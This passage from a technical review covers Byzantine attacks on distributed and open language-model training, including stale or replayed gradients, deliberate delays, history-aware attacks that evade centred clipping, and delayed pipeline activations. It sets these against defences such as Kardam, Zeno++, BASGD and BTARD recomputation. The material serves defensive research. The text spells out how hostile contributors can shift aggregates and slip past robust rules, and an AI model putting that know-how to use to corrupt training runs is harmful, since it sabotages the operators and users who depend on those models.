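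Malinovsky and colleagues also trained a language model with 38 million parameters on short stories, using the geometric median to combine updates. Two of the nine workers sent −5 times the mean of the honest updates, which would have reversed a plain average. The attack raised perplexity per byte from 1.875 to 1.876 with Muon, from 2.27 to 2.32 with AdamW (a common variant of Adam), and from 5.04 to 8.04 with plain gradient descent. The choice of optimiser can therefore matter as much as the aggregation rule, although this model is far smaller than those in current open runs.

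IPM remains a standard test, but researchers no longer always fix its strength in advance. In *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026), the attackers send (1 − t) times the honest gradient and search for the most damaging t, which is equivalent to searching over ε = t − 1. An operator should do the same and include ε = 0, since sending only zeros can stall training that uses the median. The search should also start from a checkpoint late in training, because a defence that passes while gradients are large may fail once they have shrunk.

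## Limiting the harm from stale updates

ALIE and IPM rely on made-up updates, but a saboteur can also do harm by sending a genuine gradient that is out of date. Such sabotage is hard to distinguish from an accidental delay, because honest contributors often send late updates because of slow processors, weak connections or temporary disconnections.

A synchronous run waits for everyone in each round, so the slowest contributor determines how long the round takes. An asynchronous run applies each update as soon as it arrives, then sends the newest model back to that contributor. This keeps fast machines busy, but they keep changing the model while a slow one is computing. Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018), in *Asynchronous Byzantine Machine Learning (the case of SGD)*, pointed out that a slow honest worker sends a correct gradient for an old version of the model. A saboteur who does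 this on purpose looks like an honest volunteer with an old graphics card. Recomputing the gradient would confirm that it is correct, as long as the sender states truthfully which version it used.

### Old gradients, replays and deliberate waiting

A stale gradient is newly computed on an outdated model, whereas a replay copies an earlier message and requires no new computation. An attacker who replays the same gradient every round keeps pushing the model in the same direction. Comparing each message's hash with those of earlier messages catches exact copies but, as with ALIE, misses copies with added noise.

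A participant can do damage by deliberately responding late, even if every number it sends is correct. If honest participants need 60 seconds per round and the run waits up to 120, one participant who always responds after 119 seconds nearly doubles the training time. This slowdown does not appear in a plot of loss against steps, so the operator should also plot loss against hours.

Some participants never respond. In Gorbunov and colleagues' protocol, a peer that does not receive data before a timeout can have the silent peer removed, but is removed too. If honest peers use this only against attackers, each use removes at least one attacker and at most one honest peer. With 7 attackers among 16 peers, removing one of each lowers the attackers' share from 43.8% to 42.9%. But if one honest peer removes another over a dropped connection, the attackers hold 7 of the remaining 14 places and the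 honest peers lose their majority.

### How wrong an old gradient can be

If F is the loss and a gradient is k steps old, its error is at most L, the limit on how fast the gradient can change (the smoothness constant), times the distance the model has moved since:

‖∇F(xₜ) − ∇F(xₜ₋ₖ)‖ ≤ L‖xₜ − xₜ₋ₖ‖ ≤ L·k·s

If a gradient was computed on a version of the model that is k steps old, and the longest of those steps has length s, the model has since moved a distance of at most k·s. It moves that far only if all the steps have length s and point the same way. Sampling noise and differences between contributors' data add further error, but they affect fresh gradients too.

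The old gradient still points downhill as long as its error is shorter than the current gradient. In the table, we apply this condition to a gradient 20 steps old, with L = 1.

| | Early in training | Late, same learning rate | Late, learning rate cut tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the current gradient | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Length of each combined update, noise included | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Learning rate | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
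| Greatest distance moved in 20 steps | 2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Greatest error | 2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Error as a share of the current gradient | 20% | 200% | 20% |

Early in training, a stale gradient differs from the current one by at most a fifth of the current one's length. Late in training, the gradient has shrunk a hundredfold, but the steps have shrunk only tenfold because they are now mostly noise. The error can then be twice as long as the current gradient, which is enough to reverse its direction. Cutting the learning rate shortens the steps and makes the same delay harmless again.

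These are worst cases. If the late steps point in random directions, they mostly cancel out, and 20 of them move the model about 0.045 instead of 0.2. The error is then about 45% of the gradient's size, so the old gradient still points downhill.

Nobody knows L exactly for a large network, but an operator can measure the error directly by comparing the gradient of one large batch on the current model with its gradient on a copy saved k steps earlier. In a run that exchanges pseudo-gradients every 30 local steps, k should be at least 30, because an update that arrives one round late is already 30 steps old.

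### Defences for late updates

The simplest defence is a fixed deadline for each round. A participant then gains nothing by delaying on purpose, but every round lasts until the deadline. Lidin and colleagues described a 1.2-billion-parameter run that combined a fixed submission window with a score for how closely each contributor's model matched the current one.

Without rounds, the server has no set of simultaneous updates to compare, so it cannot simply take their median. Fast attackers are a bigger problem than slow ones because they can send many updates for each honest one, and every update the server accepts makes the gradients that others are still computing more out of date. Damaskinos and colleagues proved that a single attacker can defeat any asynchronous method that limits neither delays nor the number of successive gradients it accepts from one worker. In their proof, the attacker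 can steer the model wherever it likes once the server accepts only its gradients. A server that can test gradients on trusted data may be able to prevent this.

The server can give older updates less weight. Damaskinos and colleagues simulated delays averaging 12 steps on an image-classification task, and training diverged unless the server discounted old updates. A weight of e^(−0.2τ), where τ is the age in steps, worked better than 1/(1 + τ), though the reverse was true when delays were much longer. A steeper discount, e^(−0.5τ), slowed training because it left a 12-step-old gradient with 0.2% of its weight.

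Discounting old gradients limits the harm from workers that are late but honest. It doesn't stop an attacker from labelling an old gradient as new, because in this scheme workers report which version of the model they used. The server can record which version it sent to each worker, but not which one the worker used.

**Filtering by rate of change.** Kardam, a system by Damaskinos and colleagues, combines discounting with two filters. One is the Lipschitz filter, named after the mathematical term for a limit on how fast a function changes. It divides the difference between a new gradient and the last one applied by the distance the model has just moved. If 3 of 10 workers may be attackers, the filter rejects the gradient when this ratio is above the 70th percentile of the workers' recent ratios.

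Kardam's other filter limits how often each worker can contribute. If the system allows for f attackers, any group of f workers may supply at most f of every 2f + 1 consecutive updates. With f = 3, every seven consecutive updates must come from seven different workers. If three of ten workers are attackers and send nothing, the seven honest workers have to take turns, and training is again only as fast as the slowest of them.

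In the original tests, Kardam discarded 20 to 28% of gradients when nobody attacked, and all the attackers' gradients when 3 of 10 workers multiplied theirs by −10. In later tests with the same kind of attack, *Zeno++* found that Kardam also discarded nearly 99% of honest gradients. Yang and Li (2020), in *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning*, tested it with 3 attackers among 30 workers and found that it rejected 51.1% of honest gradients and 51.1% of the attackers'. The two rates also matched at stricter settings, so in that test the filter did no better than discarding gradients at random.

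**Checking against trusted data.** In Zeno++, the server computes a gradient v on a small trusted sample and rescales each incoming gradient g to the same length. It accepts g if

γ⟨v, g⟩ − ρ‖g‖² ≥ −γε.

The left side estimates how much the update would lower the loss on the sample, minus a penalty for the update's length, and ε sets how much leeway the test allows. A gradient passes if it is still useful, whatever its age. The method doesn't need a majority of workers to be honest, and in tests on CIFAR-10 it still made progress when 8 of 10 workers were attackers. But it also rejected about half of the honest gradients.

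With the experiments' settings (γ = 0.1, ρ = 0.002 and ε = 0.1), even an exactly reversed gradient passes once v is shorter than about 0.31. The rescaling keeps such an update short, but an operator should still reduce the leeway ε as the gradient shrinks late in training.

Yang and Li's method, BASGD, collects gradients in buffers so that the server again has a set of updates to compare. The server assigns each worker to one of several buffers and averages the gradients that arrive in each. Once every buffer holds at least one gradient, the server combines the buffers with a robust rule such as the median and updates the model. An attacker who floods the server fills only one buffer. Yang and Li recommend 2r + 1 buffers to withstand r attackers with the median. More buffers give more protection but make updates less frequent, and accuracy without attackers fell as Yang and Li added buffers.

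If a buffer stays empty for too long, the server discards everything it has collected and spreads the workers that have responded across the buffers. This stops one silent worker from blocking the run. But if all the workers in one buffer are attackers, they can respond until the server reassigns them and then go silent, which wastes another waiting period.

With 30 workers and simulated delays, a version with momentum took 2 to 10% longer than ordinary asynchronous training to process the same data. It was far more accurate than Kardam when attackers flipped the sign of their gradients and scaled them up tenfold, and it also did better in most tests with the ALIE and IPM attacks.

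**Weighting by number of updates.** Dahan and Levy (2025), in *Weight for Robustness*, keep each worker's latest submission and weight it by how many updates that worker has sent. Each submission draws on the worker's whole history, so a worker who has sent more updates usually has a less noisy estimate. One such rule, the weighted median, sorts the values and picks the one at which the running total of weights passes half of the overall total. In image-classification tests with 17 workers, 8 of them attackers, weighted rules were more accurate than unweighted ones.

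The attackers' share of updates matters more than their share of workers. One attacker who works ten times as fast as each of nine honest workers sends 10 of every 19 updates, a majority. In *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling*, Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues (2026) sharply reduce the weight of updates from faster clients. In their experiments, this sometimes improved training even without attackers. It also seems safer for an open run, where a participant who skips the computation can be the fastest.

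| Defence | What it assumes | What happens to slow honest contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline | honest contributors can finish in time | it excludes everyone who misses the deadline |
| Discount by age | contributors report the model version truthfully | very late updates count for almost nothing |
| Kardam | fewer than a third of workers are attackers, and the server can identify each worker | it rejects some whose old model lies where the gradient changes quickly |
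| Zeno++ | the server has trusted data similar to the training data | it rejects updates that no longer lower the loss enough |
| BASGD | attackers and very late workers together stay within the robust rule's limit | very late workers use up part of the allowance for attackers |
| Weighting by number of updates | attackers send under half of all updates at every point, everyone samples the same data, each worker's delays stay fairly steady and the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) | they keep a vote, but a small one |

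The convexity assumption does not hold for neural networks, so Dahan and Levy's proof does not cover language models. Their experiments, like most of those above, used small image classifiers.

### Why old messages did more harm in a pipeline

Two experiments with delayed messages gave very different results, and the shorter delay did far more damage.

| | Gorbunov and colleagues | Dolatabadi and colleagues |
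|---|---|---|
| Model | ResNet-18 image classifier | language model with 0.6 billion parameters |
| What attackers delayed | gradients for the whole model | activations, or their gradients, passed between stages |
| Delay | 1,000 steps | 100 steps |
| Attackers | 7 of 16 peers | a quarter of the workers in each stage, with a quarter of those active at once |
| Defence | clipping, recomputation and bans | none |
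| Result | training recovered | final loss of 7.7 with delayed activations and 10.2 with delayed activation gradients, against 3.8 without an attack |

Gorbunov and colleagues also omitted the delayed-gradient attack from their results for the language model ALBERT-large "due to its inefficiency", but gave no figures. The losses in the pipeline test correspond to perplexities of about 2,150 and 25,800, compared with 46 for the clean run. With Dolatabadi and colleagues' monitor running, the final loss stayed close to 3.8 in both cases.

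Part of the difference comes from the defences. Gorbunov and colleagues used a protocol that clipped the old gradients and usually banned the attackers within about 150 steps, whereas nothing stopped the attackers in the unprotected pipeline. Their result therefore does not show that old gradients would be harmless without defences.

The kind of message probably matters more, although neither team tested this and the explanation here is inferred from how the two systems work. A gradient for the whole model estimates how to lower the loss in general, so it remains useful if the model has not changed much. An activation describes one particular batch of text. Dolatabadi and colleagues' attackers sent activations from 100 steps earlier, which normally belong to a different batch, so the later stages would process one text while the final stage compared their predictions with another. The staleness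 bound does not protect against this, because the activations would be wrong even if the model had not changed at all.

Old activation gradients would cause a similar mismatch in the backward pass. In a simple layer, a weight's gradient is the input multiplied by the gradient that the next stage returns. Suppose two batches have inputs of 1 and −1 and returned gradients of 2 and −2. Both products are 2 if each input is matched with its own gradient, and −2 if the gradients are swapped. If they are paired at random, the average is 0. Most of the harm must have come from the misleading values in the old messages rather than from lost information, because the final loss was only 3.9 when attackers returned zeros instead.

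A pipeline also spreads the damage. Going by the set-up's percentages, only six or seven of the 128 workers were sending old messages at any one time. But if they were scattered at random across the eight parallel pipelines, more than half of the pipelines contained at least one.

An operator could test whether the mismatch between batches is the main cause of the harm by running two attacks on a small pipeline. In the first, the attackers would process the current batch with weights from 100 steps earlier. In the second, they would use the current weights but send activations from an old batch. If the mismatch is the main cause, the old weights should do little harm and the old batch should do nearly as much harm as the original attack.

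## Estimating the slowdown that a defence still allows

Operators of a data-parallel run can estimate the slowdown that a defence still allows before testing any attacks. They need the attacker share δ, the gradient noise σ, the size of the true gradient, and how far attackers can shift the combined update.

### How far attackers can push each rule

Suppose the honest values for one parameter follow a bell curve with spread σ, and every attacker sends a value below all of them. Half of all submissions must lie below the median. Attackers already supply a share δ of them, so the share of honest values below the median is only

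(0.5 − δ)/(1 − δ).

At δ = 0.2 this is 37.5%. On a bell curve, 37.5% of values lie below −0.32σ, so the median is 0.32σ too low.

If the attackers all send low values, a trimmed mean that drops as many values from each end as there are attackers removes all of theirs, but it also removes an equal number of the highest honest values. At δ = 0.2 it loses the highest quarter of the honest values, and the rest average −0.42σ. Attackers can therefore shift the trimmed mean more easily than the median, although it is less noisy than the median when there is no attack.

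Centred clipping limits the total length of the shift instead. If the reference point is the honest mean and the honest deviations cancel out, the attackers can move the result by at most δτ in one pass. The table's comparison with the other rules holds if τ equals the typical distance of an honest update from the mean and the attackers spread their shift evenly over all parameters.

| Rule | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.4 |
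|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.14σ | 0.32σ | 0.97σ |
| Trimmed mean | 0.21σ | 0.42σ | 1.09σ |
| Centred clipping, one pass from the honest mean | 0.10σ | 0.20σ | 0.40σ |
| Centred clipping, after many rounds | 0.11σ | 0.26σ | 0.89σ |

The last row is higher because each round's result becomes the next round's reference point. If attackers always push the same way, the reference drifts until the honest updates pull it back as hard as the attackers push it. With honest updates at a distance R from their mean and a drift of length e, the balance is

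(1 − δ)τ · e/√(R² + e²) = δτ.

The radius τ cancels out. As long as τ is no larger than R, a smaller radius slows the drift but does not reduce its final size.

A limit on length does little to reduce the median's shift. At δ = 0.2, attackers in a large group only have to send values below −0.32σ to cause this shift. Sending −0.5σ for every parameter would be enough, and that deviation is half as long as an honest worker's noise.

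### Comparing the shift with the gradient

A shift of 0.32σ hardly matters to a parameter whose true gradient is 3σ, but it reverses the sign of one whose gradient is 0.1σ. It is also hard to detect in a single round, because the average of 16 honest workers has noise of 0.25σ, nearly as large as the shift. Adding workers doesn't reduce the shift if the attacker share stays the same. With 800 honest workers among 1,000, the noise in one round falls to 0.035σ, but the shift is still 0.32σ.

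To turn the shift into lost progress, let gₖ be the true gradient of parameter k, σₖ its noise, and b the figure from the table (0.32 for the median at δ = 0.2). If the attackers push every parameter against its gradient, the share of normal progress that remains is

1 − b · Σ|gₖ|σₖ / Σgₖ².

A negative result means the attackers can make the loss rise. An operator can measure both sums on trusted machines at a saved checkpoint, using a batch large enough to make the noise in gₖ small. If every parameter's gradient equals σ, the median at δ = 0.2 keeps 68% of the progress, and the run needs about 1.5 times as many steps at a fixed learning rate. If every gradient is 0.5σ, the run needs 2.8 times as many.

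These figures are based on bell-curve noise, so they are optimistic when the noise is lopsided and attackers are few. Karimireddy and colleagues give an example in which honest workers occasionally send a very large value, and attackers can imitate them. At δ = 0.01, no rule can guarantee an error below about 0.035σ in that example, whereas the median would shift by only 0.013σ under bell-curve noise.

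### A limit for rules without memory

Karimireddy and colleagues also proved that some of this harm is unavoidable for any method that doesn't use information about who sent what in earlier rounds. Their proof covers every method whose result stays the same when someone shuffles the contributors' names within each round. These methods include the median, the trimmed mean, Krum, Bulyan and centred clipping of raw gradients, which carries forward the last combined result but no record of individual senders.

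The proof compares two runs that look identical to the server, each training a model with a single parameter x. In the first run, everyone is honest, and a contributor's gradient is x on 96% of draws and x − 5 on the other 4%, which come from rare but important examples. The average gradient is x − 0.2, so the loss is lowest at x = 0.2. In the second run, the honest gradient is always x, so the loss is lowest at x = 0, but attackers send x − 5 as often as it appeared in the first run.

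The server receives the same collection of numbers in both runs, so it has to settle on the same x, which is wrong in at least one of them. That x is wrong for the first run if the server discards the rare gradients, and for the second if it keeps them. In general, however long training continues, the excess loss is at least of the order δσ²/μ, where μ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum.

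Malinovsky and colleagues point out that the theorem shows only that such a problem exists, not that every memoryless rule fails on every model. It also requires at least 4(1 + ln T) attackers in a run of T rounds, or about 41 for 10,000 rounds. It doesn't cover a run with 15 contributors, although ALIE and IPM can still do damage there.

A server with memory could tell the two runs apart, because in the second one the same accounts keep sending the rare value. This works only if attackers keep the same accounts. If a different set of contributors can attack in every round, the lower bound applies to all methods, including those with memory. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance, which may be difficult in an open run.

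### What worker momentum changes

The simplest way to use history is for each worker to send a running average of its gradients, known as worker momentum. This multiplies independent noise by √((1 − β)/(1 + β)), which is 0.23 at β = 0.9 and 0.07 at β = 0.99. The shifts in the table are proportional to the spread of honest workers' updates, so they shrink by the same factors. Attackers who don't reduce their shifts to match become easier to detect. Momentum that the server applies after combining the updates doesn't give this protection, because the shift is already in the result.

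The next table applies this to the median when each parameter's noise is ten times its gradient. It gives the number of steps needed at a fixed learning rate, compared with a run in which nobody shifts the updates.

| Attacker share | No momentum | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | wrong direction | × 1.5 | × 1.1 |
| 20% | wrong direction | × 3.7 | × 1.3 |
| 40% | wrong direction | wrong direction | × 3.2 |

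These calculations assume that the gradient barely changes while momentum averages it. The averaged gradients have a mean age of 9 steps at β = 0.9 and 99 steps at β = 0.99, so heavy momentum brings back the problem of stale updates. Pseudo-gradients offer some of the same protection, because adding up 30 local steps cuts the noise-to-signal ratio to about 18% of its value for a single step, again if the gradient changes little in the meantime.

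If β is fixed, the shift that attackers can cause also does not shrink in longer runs. At β = 0.9 and δ = 0.2, they can still move the median by 0.07σ. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the error approaches zero if β is set closer to 1 for longer runs, with 1 − β inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps. A run four times as long would use 0.95 instead of 0.9. An operator who leaves β at 0.9 regardless of run length does not get that guarantee.

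### From a convergence rate to a slowdown

With worker momentum and a suitable robust rule, the number of steps needed is of the order

1/ε² + σ²/(nε⁴) + δσ²/ε⁴,

in the form that Gorbunov and colleagues give. Here n is the number of contributors, and training has reached its target accuracy when the squared length of the gradient is at most ε². The first term is the cost of training without noise. The second is the cost of the noise, which more contributors reduce, and the third is the cost of the attackers, which more contributors do not reduce.

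For a demanding target (small ε), the last two terms dominate. Dividing the attacked run's cost by the clean run's gives

(1/n + δ)/(1/n) = 1 + δn.

Since δn is the number of attackers, one attacker doubles the number of steps and ten attackers multiply it by 11, up to constants. The table shows a run that grows while attackers remain 10% of its contributors, with step counts given relative to a clean run with ten contributors.

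| Contributors | Steps without attackers | Steps with 10% attackers | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 101 |

Growing from 100 contributors to 1,000 saves only 8% of the steps. By this formula, an attacked run can never train faster than a clean run with 1/δ contributors, which is ten in this example (δ = 0.1) and five at δ = 0.2. Recruiting more volunteers therefore gains little speed for the electricity they use, unless the operator also lowers the attacker share.

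The proof for centred clipping multiplies δ by a constant of up to 4,000, which would make the formal guarantee useless as a forecast. The formula is more useful for showing how the slowdown grows than for predicting its size. It also gives an upper limit, which a particular attack may not reach.

Attackers also slow training much less when gradients are large. With ten contributors, one of them an attacker, the three terms give a slowdown of 9% if the noise has the same length as the target gradient and 91% if it is ten times as long. A test that stops early in training, while gradients are still large, will therefore make a defence look better than it is.

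The theorem also gives formulas for tuning, which, ignoring constants, divide both the learning rate and 1 − β by √(1 + δn). For 100 contributors including 10 attackers, that divisor is 3.3, so β would rise from 0.9 to 0.97. Operators who raise the learning rate as more contributors join should raise it by less if some of them may be hostile.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved a better convergence rate for a variant called momentum-based variance reduction. Each contributor computes the gradient of the same batch on both the new and the previous model, and uses the difference to correct its running average. This lowers the slowdown factor to about √(1 + δn), or 3.3 with ten attackers, but requires two gradients per step instead of one. Protocols that ban attackers can avoid a slowdown that grows with the number of attackers over a long training run, because each attacker can do harm only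 a limited number of times.

### An attack that uses history too

In experiments by Karimireddy and colleagues, centred clipping with worker momentum came close to clean training under both ALIE and IPM. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) argued that this success gave "a false sense of security". ALIE and IPM build their updates around the current honest mean, but the server clips around the previous round's result, so the gap between these two points uses up part of the length that clipping allows. Attackers who build their updates around the server's reference point can use the full length for the harmful part.

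Their attack also relies on keeping its direction steady from round to round. Under ordinary ALIE, the shifts in consecutive rounds had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 without momentum and 0.995 at β = 0.9. When the attackers instead reversed the shift every other round, a model trained with the trimmed mean converged normally.

The main experiments used 25 workers to train image classifiers. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for centred clipping with τ = 1, when all workers held similar data.

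| Attackers | New attack, no momentum | New attack, β = 0.9 | New attack, β = 0.99 | ALIE, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.4% | 85.4% | 85.1% | 87.7% |
| 2 | 45.1% | 80.0% | 79.6% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 34.4% | 71.6% | 65.9% | 85.8% |
| 5 | 22.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% | 80.1% |
| 7 | 22.6% | 34.0% | 45.8% | 54.8% |

Momentum helped a lot, but it did not restore normal accuracy once there were more than one or two attackers. The gap was wider on the harder CIFAR-100 task. With five attackers and β = 0.99, accuracy was 19% under the new attack and 59% under ALIE.

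These results are consistent with the convergence proof, which covers attacker shares only up to 10%, allows a large constant, and requires a learning rate and momentum that depend on the length of the run. Two attackers among 25 are within that limit, at 8%, but they still lower accuracy by several points at the settings people actually use.

As the drift calculation suggests, a smaller clipping radius τ did not reliably help. With five attackers and β = 0.9, accuracy was 39.8% at τ = 0.1 and 46.2% at τ = 1. At β = 0.99 the smaller radius did better, with 64.8% against 48.9%. But when workers held different data, the CIFAR-10 model did not train properly with τ = 0.1 and momentum, even without attackers. Karimireddy and colleagues had found that the radius made little difference to centred clipping, but they tested this without momentum.

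A direction check could make matters worse. At τ = 1 and β = 0.9, the honest workers' mean had an average cosine similarity of 0.07 with the server's reference point, compared with 0.44 for the attackers' updates. A filter that rejected the least similar updates would have removed honest workers' updates first.

Özfatura and colleagues assumed that attackers could predict the honest updates. However, a version of their attack that used only the previous combined result, which every participant in an open run normally has, was also quite effective.

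Their defence makes the reference point hard to predict. The server sorts workers by how closely their updates align with the current reference, then forms small groups that each contain a random mix of high-ranking and low-ranking workers. It averages the first group's updates, clips that average around the reference, and uses the result as the reference for the next group. With β = 0.9, this brought CIFAR-10 accuracy close to the clean level under the attacks they tried. They claim "complete robustness" against their own attack, but fully restoring clean accuracy took a second clipping step. Against the other attacks, the version with that step did no better than ordinary centred clipping. An operator should also test the defence against attackers who know about the grouping.

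### When contributors hold different data

The calculations so far assume that all participants sample from the same data. As Gorbunov and colleagues note, He and colleagues proved in 2020 that without this assumption there is a limit to the accuracy any method can reach.

Suppose the training data of eight contributors favour a parameter value of 0, and the other two contributors' updates favour 5. If all ten are honest, the best shared value is 1. If the two are attackers, it is 0. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so any value it chooses will be off by at least 0.5 in one of them. Tracking which contributor sent each update doesn't help, because the same two accounts send the unusual updates either way. Larger batches and momentum don't help either, because the disagreement between contributors is not noise.

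Researchers measure this disagreement with ζ, the spread of honest contributors' true gradients around their common mean. In the example, ζ is 2 if everyone is honest. The two possible answers differ by ζ√(δ/(1 − δ)), which is 1. At δ = 0.1, the difference would be a third of ζ.

Published guarantees contain a corresponding error floor. Bolatov and colleagues bound the smallest gradient length reached in K steps by the sum of a term that shrinks as K^(−1/4) and a constant, 4κζ. The coefficient κ measures how far the aggregation rule can stray from the honest mean, relative to the spread of the honest updates. If κ is 0.5 and ζ is 0.1, the theorem cannot guarantee a gradient length below 0.2, however long training runs. The bound by Li and colleagues has a floor of κζ² for the squared gradient, which they say matches a lower bound from Allouah and colleagues (2023). An attacked run may therefore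 stall before it reaches the target loss, and an operator who measures only slowdown could wait forever.

An attacker can do more damage when workers hold different data. In experiments by Özfatura and colleagues with three attackers, centred clipping at τ = 1, and β = 0.9, accuracy under their own attack fell from 71.6% when workers had similar data to 43.8% when each had a different mix of classes. Under the ALIE attack, it fell only from 85.8% to 83.7%. The organisers of a language-model run can avoid most of this problem by assigning every contributor random samples from one shared dataset, provided they can check that contributors use them.

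### Optimisers and momentum in recent work

Most of the theory above assumes plain gradient descent. Malinovsky and colleagues compared several optimisers using the same robust rule, a geometric median with worker momentum. They trained ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 for 500 rounds, again with 5 attackers among 25 workers. Under an attack that adapted during training, ResNet-18 reached 74.0% accuracy with Muon and 41.3% with the next best, a sign-based optimiser. The corresponding figures for the transformer were 47.1% and 35.0%.

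Much of that lead comes from faster training rather than resistance to attack, because Muon was also far ahead of the other optimisers without attackers. To separate the two effects, Malinovsky and colleagues took a model that Muon had trained for 500 rounds without attackers and trained it for 200 more, either with Muon or with an optimiser that rescales each block of parameters to a fixed length. Without an attack, Muon then reached 91.4% accuracy and the other optimiser 90.8%. Under a strong sign-flipping attack, they reached 85.0% and 82.4%. Under a second attack, the two optimisers lost such similar amounts of accuracy that the difference could not be distinguished from chance.

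Average accuracy also understates the damage. Under the adaptive attack, ResNet-18's average accuracy fell from 88.0% in clean training to 74.0%, while accuracy on its worst class fell from 72.4% to 25.1%. For a language model, the equivalent of checking accuracy by class would be to measure loss separately on each language or type of text.

In the same study, Muon's accuracy under the adaptive attack rose from 73.4% without worker momentum to 82.7% at β = 0.7, then fell to 74.0% at β = 0.9 and 51.0% at β = 0.97. An operator should therefore tune β under attack as well as in clean runs.

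Malinovsky and colleagues also tried an attack they call directional on their 38-million-parameter language model. The table shows the results for the attack's strongest version, with the increase in loss per byte of text in the last column.

| Optimiser | Perplexity per byte, clean | Perplexity per byte, attacked | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 5.04 | 7.03 | 0.33 |
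| Gradient descent with fixed-length steps | 3.62 | 3.79 | 0.05 |
| AdamW | 2.27 | 2.36 | 0.04 |
| Muon | 1.88 | 1.94 | 0.03 |

The gaps were similarly small for the last three optimisers, so limiting or rescaling the step seems to matter more than which of the three is used. Converting the gaps into slowdown would require the clean runs' loss curves.

Bolatov and colleagues studied the fixed-length version in more detail. Their proof allows the loss to curve more sharply where gradients are large, which would make ordinary steps unstable. In one test, 20 workers, 3 of them attackers, trained a digit classifier for 1,500 steps. The researchers had sorted the data by digit and divided them among the workers in that order. The method withstood attacks better than ordinary momentum without fixed-length steps. For a run of that length, the theorem requires β of about 0.97, but the experiments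 used 0.9, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to them.

Li and colleagues combined their double smoothing with compression. Each worker sends only the largest entries of the change in its smoothed gradient since its last message. The server adds each change to a stored copy of that worker's smoothed gradient, then applies a robust rule to the copies. This avoids taking the median of mostly empty updates, but the copies take up a lot of memory. For a billion parameters and 100 workers, the server must store 100 billion numbers.

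The guarantee requires on the order of 1/ε⁴ rounds, or 1/ε³ with variance reduction. But both listed rates include a noise term that adding workers does not reduce, even when κ is zero. The proof therefore doesn't show that an unattacked run gets the full benefit of extra workers.

### Measuring the slowdown of one's own run

The *ByzFL* library by González and colleagues can automate much of the testing. A single configuration file lists the numbers of honest and Byzantine contributors, how much their data differ, the aggregation rules, the attacks and the training settings. The library trains every combination. It supports federated averaging, in which contributors take several local steps between exchanges, so it can approximate a run that uses pseudo-gradients.

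The library's worst-case score uses accuracy, but an operator who wants the slowdown can use the number of steps needed to reach a target loss instead. Suppose a small model gives these results:

| Run | Steps to reach the target loss |
|---|---|
| Plain average, no attackers | 20,000 |
| Defence, no attackers | 21,000 |
| Defence, sign flipping | 23,000 |
| Defence, IPM | 26,000 |
| Defence, ALIE | 31,000 |
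| Defence, attack built around the previous result | 38,000 |

The residual slowdown is 90%, because a competent attacker will choose the last attack. The defence itself accounts for 5 percentage points of that. The average over the four attacks is 48%, but this doesn't represent any particular attacker. If an attacked run never reaches the target, the operator should report a stall and the final loss gap.

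The library's tuned versions of ALIE and IPM don't plan across rounds. González and colleagues don't list the attack by Özfatura and colleagues among those they provide, so the operator has to add it. The library's rules and attacks work directly on PyTorch tensors, so the operator can call them from the run's own training code and test with the real optimiser and compression.

Several experimental choices can distort the measured slowdown. The learning rate should stay constant, or follow a schedule long enough for the slower runs to catch up. The operator should record how many steps each run takes to reach several target losses, because the slowdown usually grows as gradients shrink. Each run should also be repeated with different random seeds. The clipping radius and momentum must stay the same across attacks, since a real defender doesn't know which attack to expect.

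The test should also use as many contributors as the real run, each with its real batch size. If noise dominates, the theory predicts a slowdown factor of about 2 for one attacker among ten contributors and 11 for ten among a hundred, even though attackers make up a tenth of both groups. One machine can simulate a hundred contributors by computing their updates one after another, so the larger test needs more time but no extra hardware.

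## Recomputing a sample of updates and banning cheats

A robust averaging rule limits the harm an attacker can do in one step, but the attacker can try again in the next. Gorbunov and colleagues' 2022 protocol, Byzantine-Tolerant All-Reduce (BTARD), also limits repeated attacks by having randomly chosen peers recompute other peers' gradients. Honest peers then ban anyone who sent a false one.

### One step of the protocol

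Every peer can read the whole training set. With n peers, a step goes as follows.

1. Each peer derives its batch from a public random seed. It can't pick its own examples, and anyone can rebuild the same batch later.
2. The peer computes its gradient, cuts it into n slices and publishes a hash of each slice, which commits it to those values.
3. The peers exchange slices as in Butterfly All-Reduce, but each peer uses centred clipping instead of averaging for the slice it combines. It publishes a hash of the result before sending it to everyone.
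4. The peers jointly draw a random number. Each publishes the hash of a secret random string and reveals the string only once all the hashes are in. The strings together give a number that nobody could predict or choose.
5. The number selects m validators and m peers for them to check. Each validator recomputes one peer's gradient and compares the hashes, instead of computing a gradient of its own for the next step.
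6. If the hashes differ, the validator accuses the peer and everyone else repeats the calculation. They ban the accused peer if the accusation is right, and the accuser if it is wrong.

Attackers commit to a gradient before they know whether anyone will check it. A false accusation makes each peer do one unnecessary recomputation, but seven attackers can make at most seven false accusations.

A peer can also return a false result for the slice it combines. To catch this, BTARD checks that the clipped deviations add up to zero, as they should once centred clipping has settled. In the earlier five-worker example with τ = 0.5, the correct result is 0.925 and the clipped deviations are −0.025, 0.075, 0.175, 0.275 and −0.5, which add up to zero. If the peer returned 0.7 instead, the sum would be 0.9. For a long slice, each peer publishes the inner product of its clipped deviation with a random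 direction, and these numbers must also add up to zero. Accomplices can publish false numbers to hide the error, but a validator who recomputes an accomplice's gradient will find the false number and can accuse both the accomplice and the peer it covered for.

### How long constant attackers last

Suppose 7 of 16 peers attack at every step, there is one validator per step, and attackers never report each other. A step leads to a ban if the validator is honest and the peer it checks is an attacker. Before any peer is banned, the probability per step is 9/16 × 7/15, or about 0.26.

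| Attackers left | Peers left | Chance of a ban in each step | Average steps to the next ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 16 | 26% | 3.8 |
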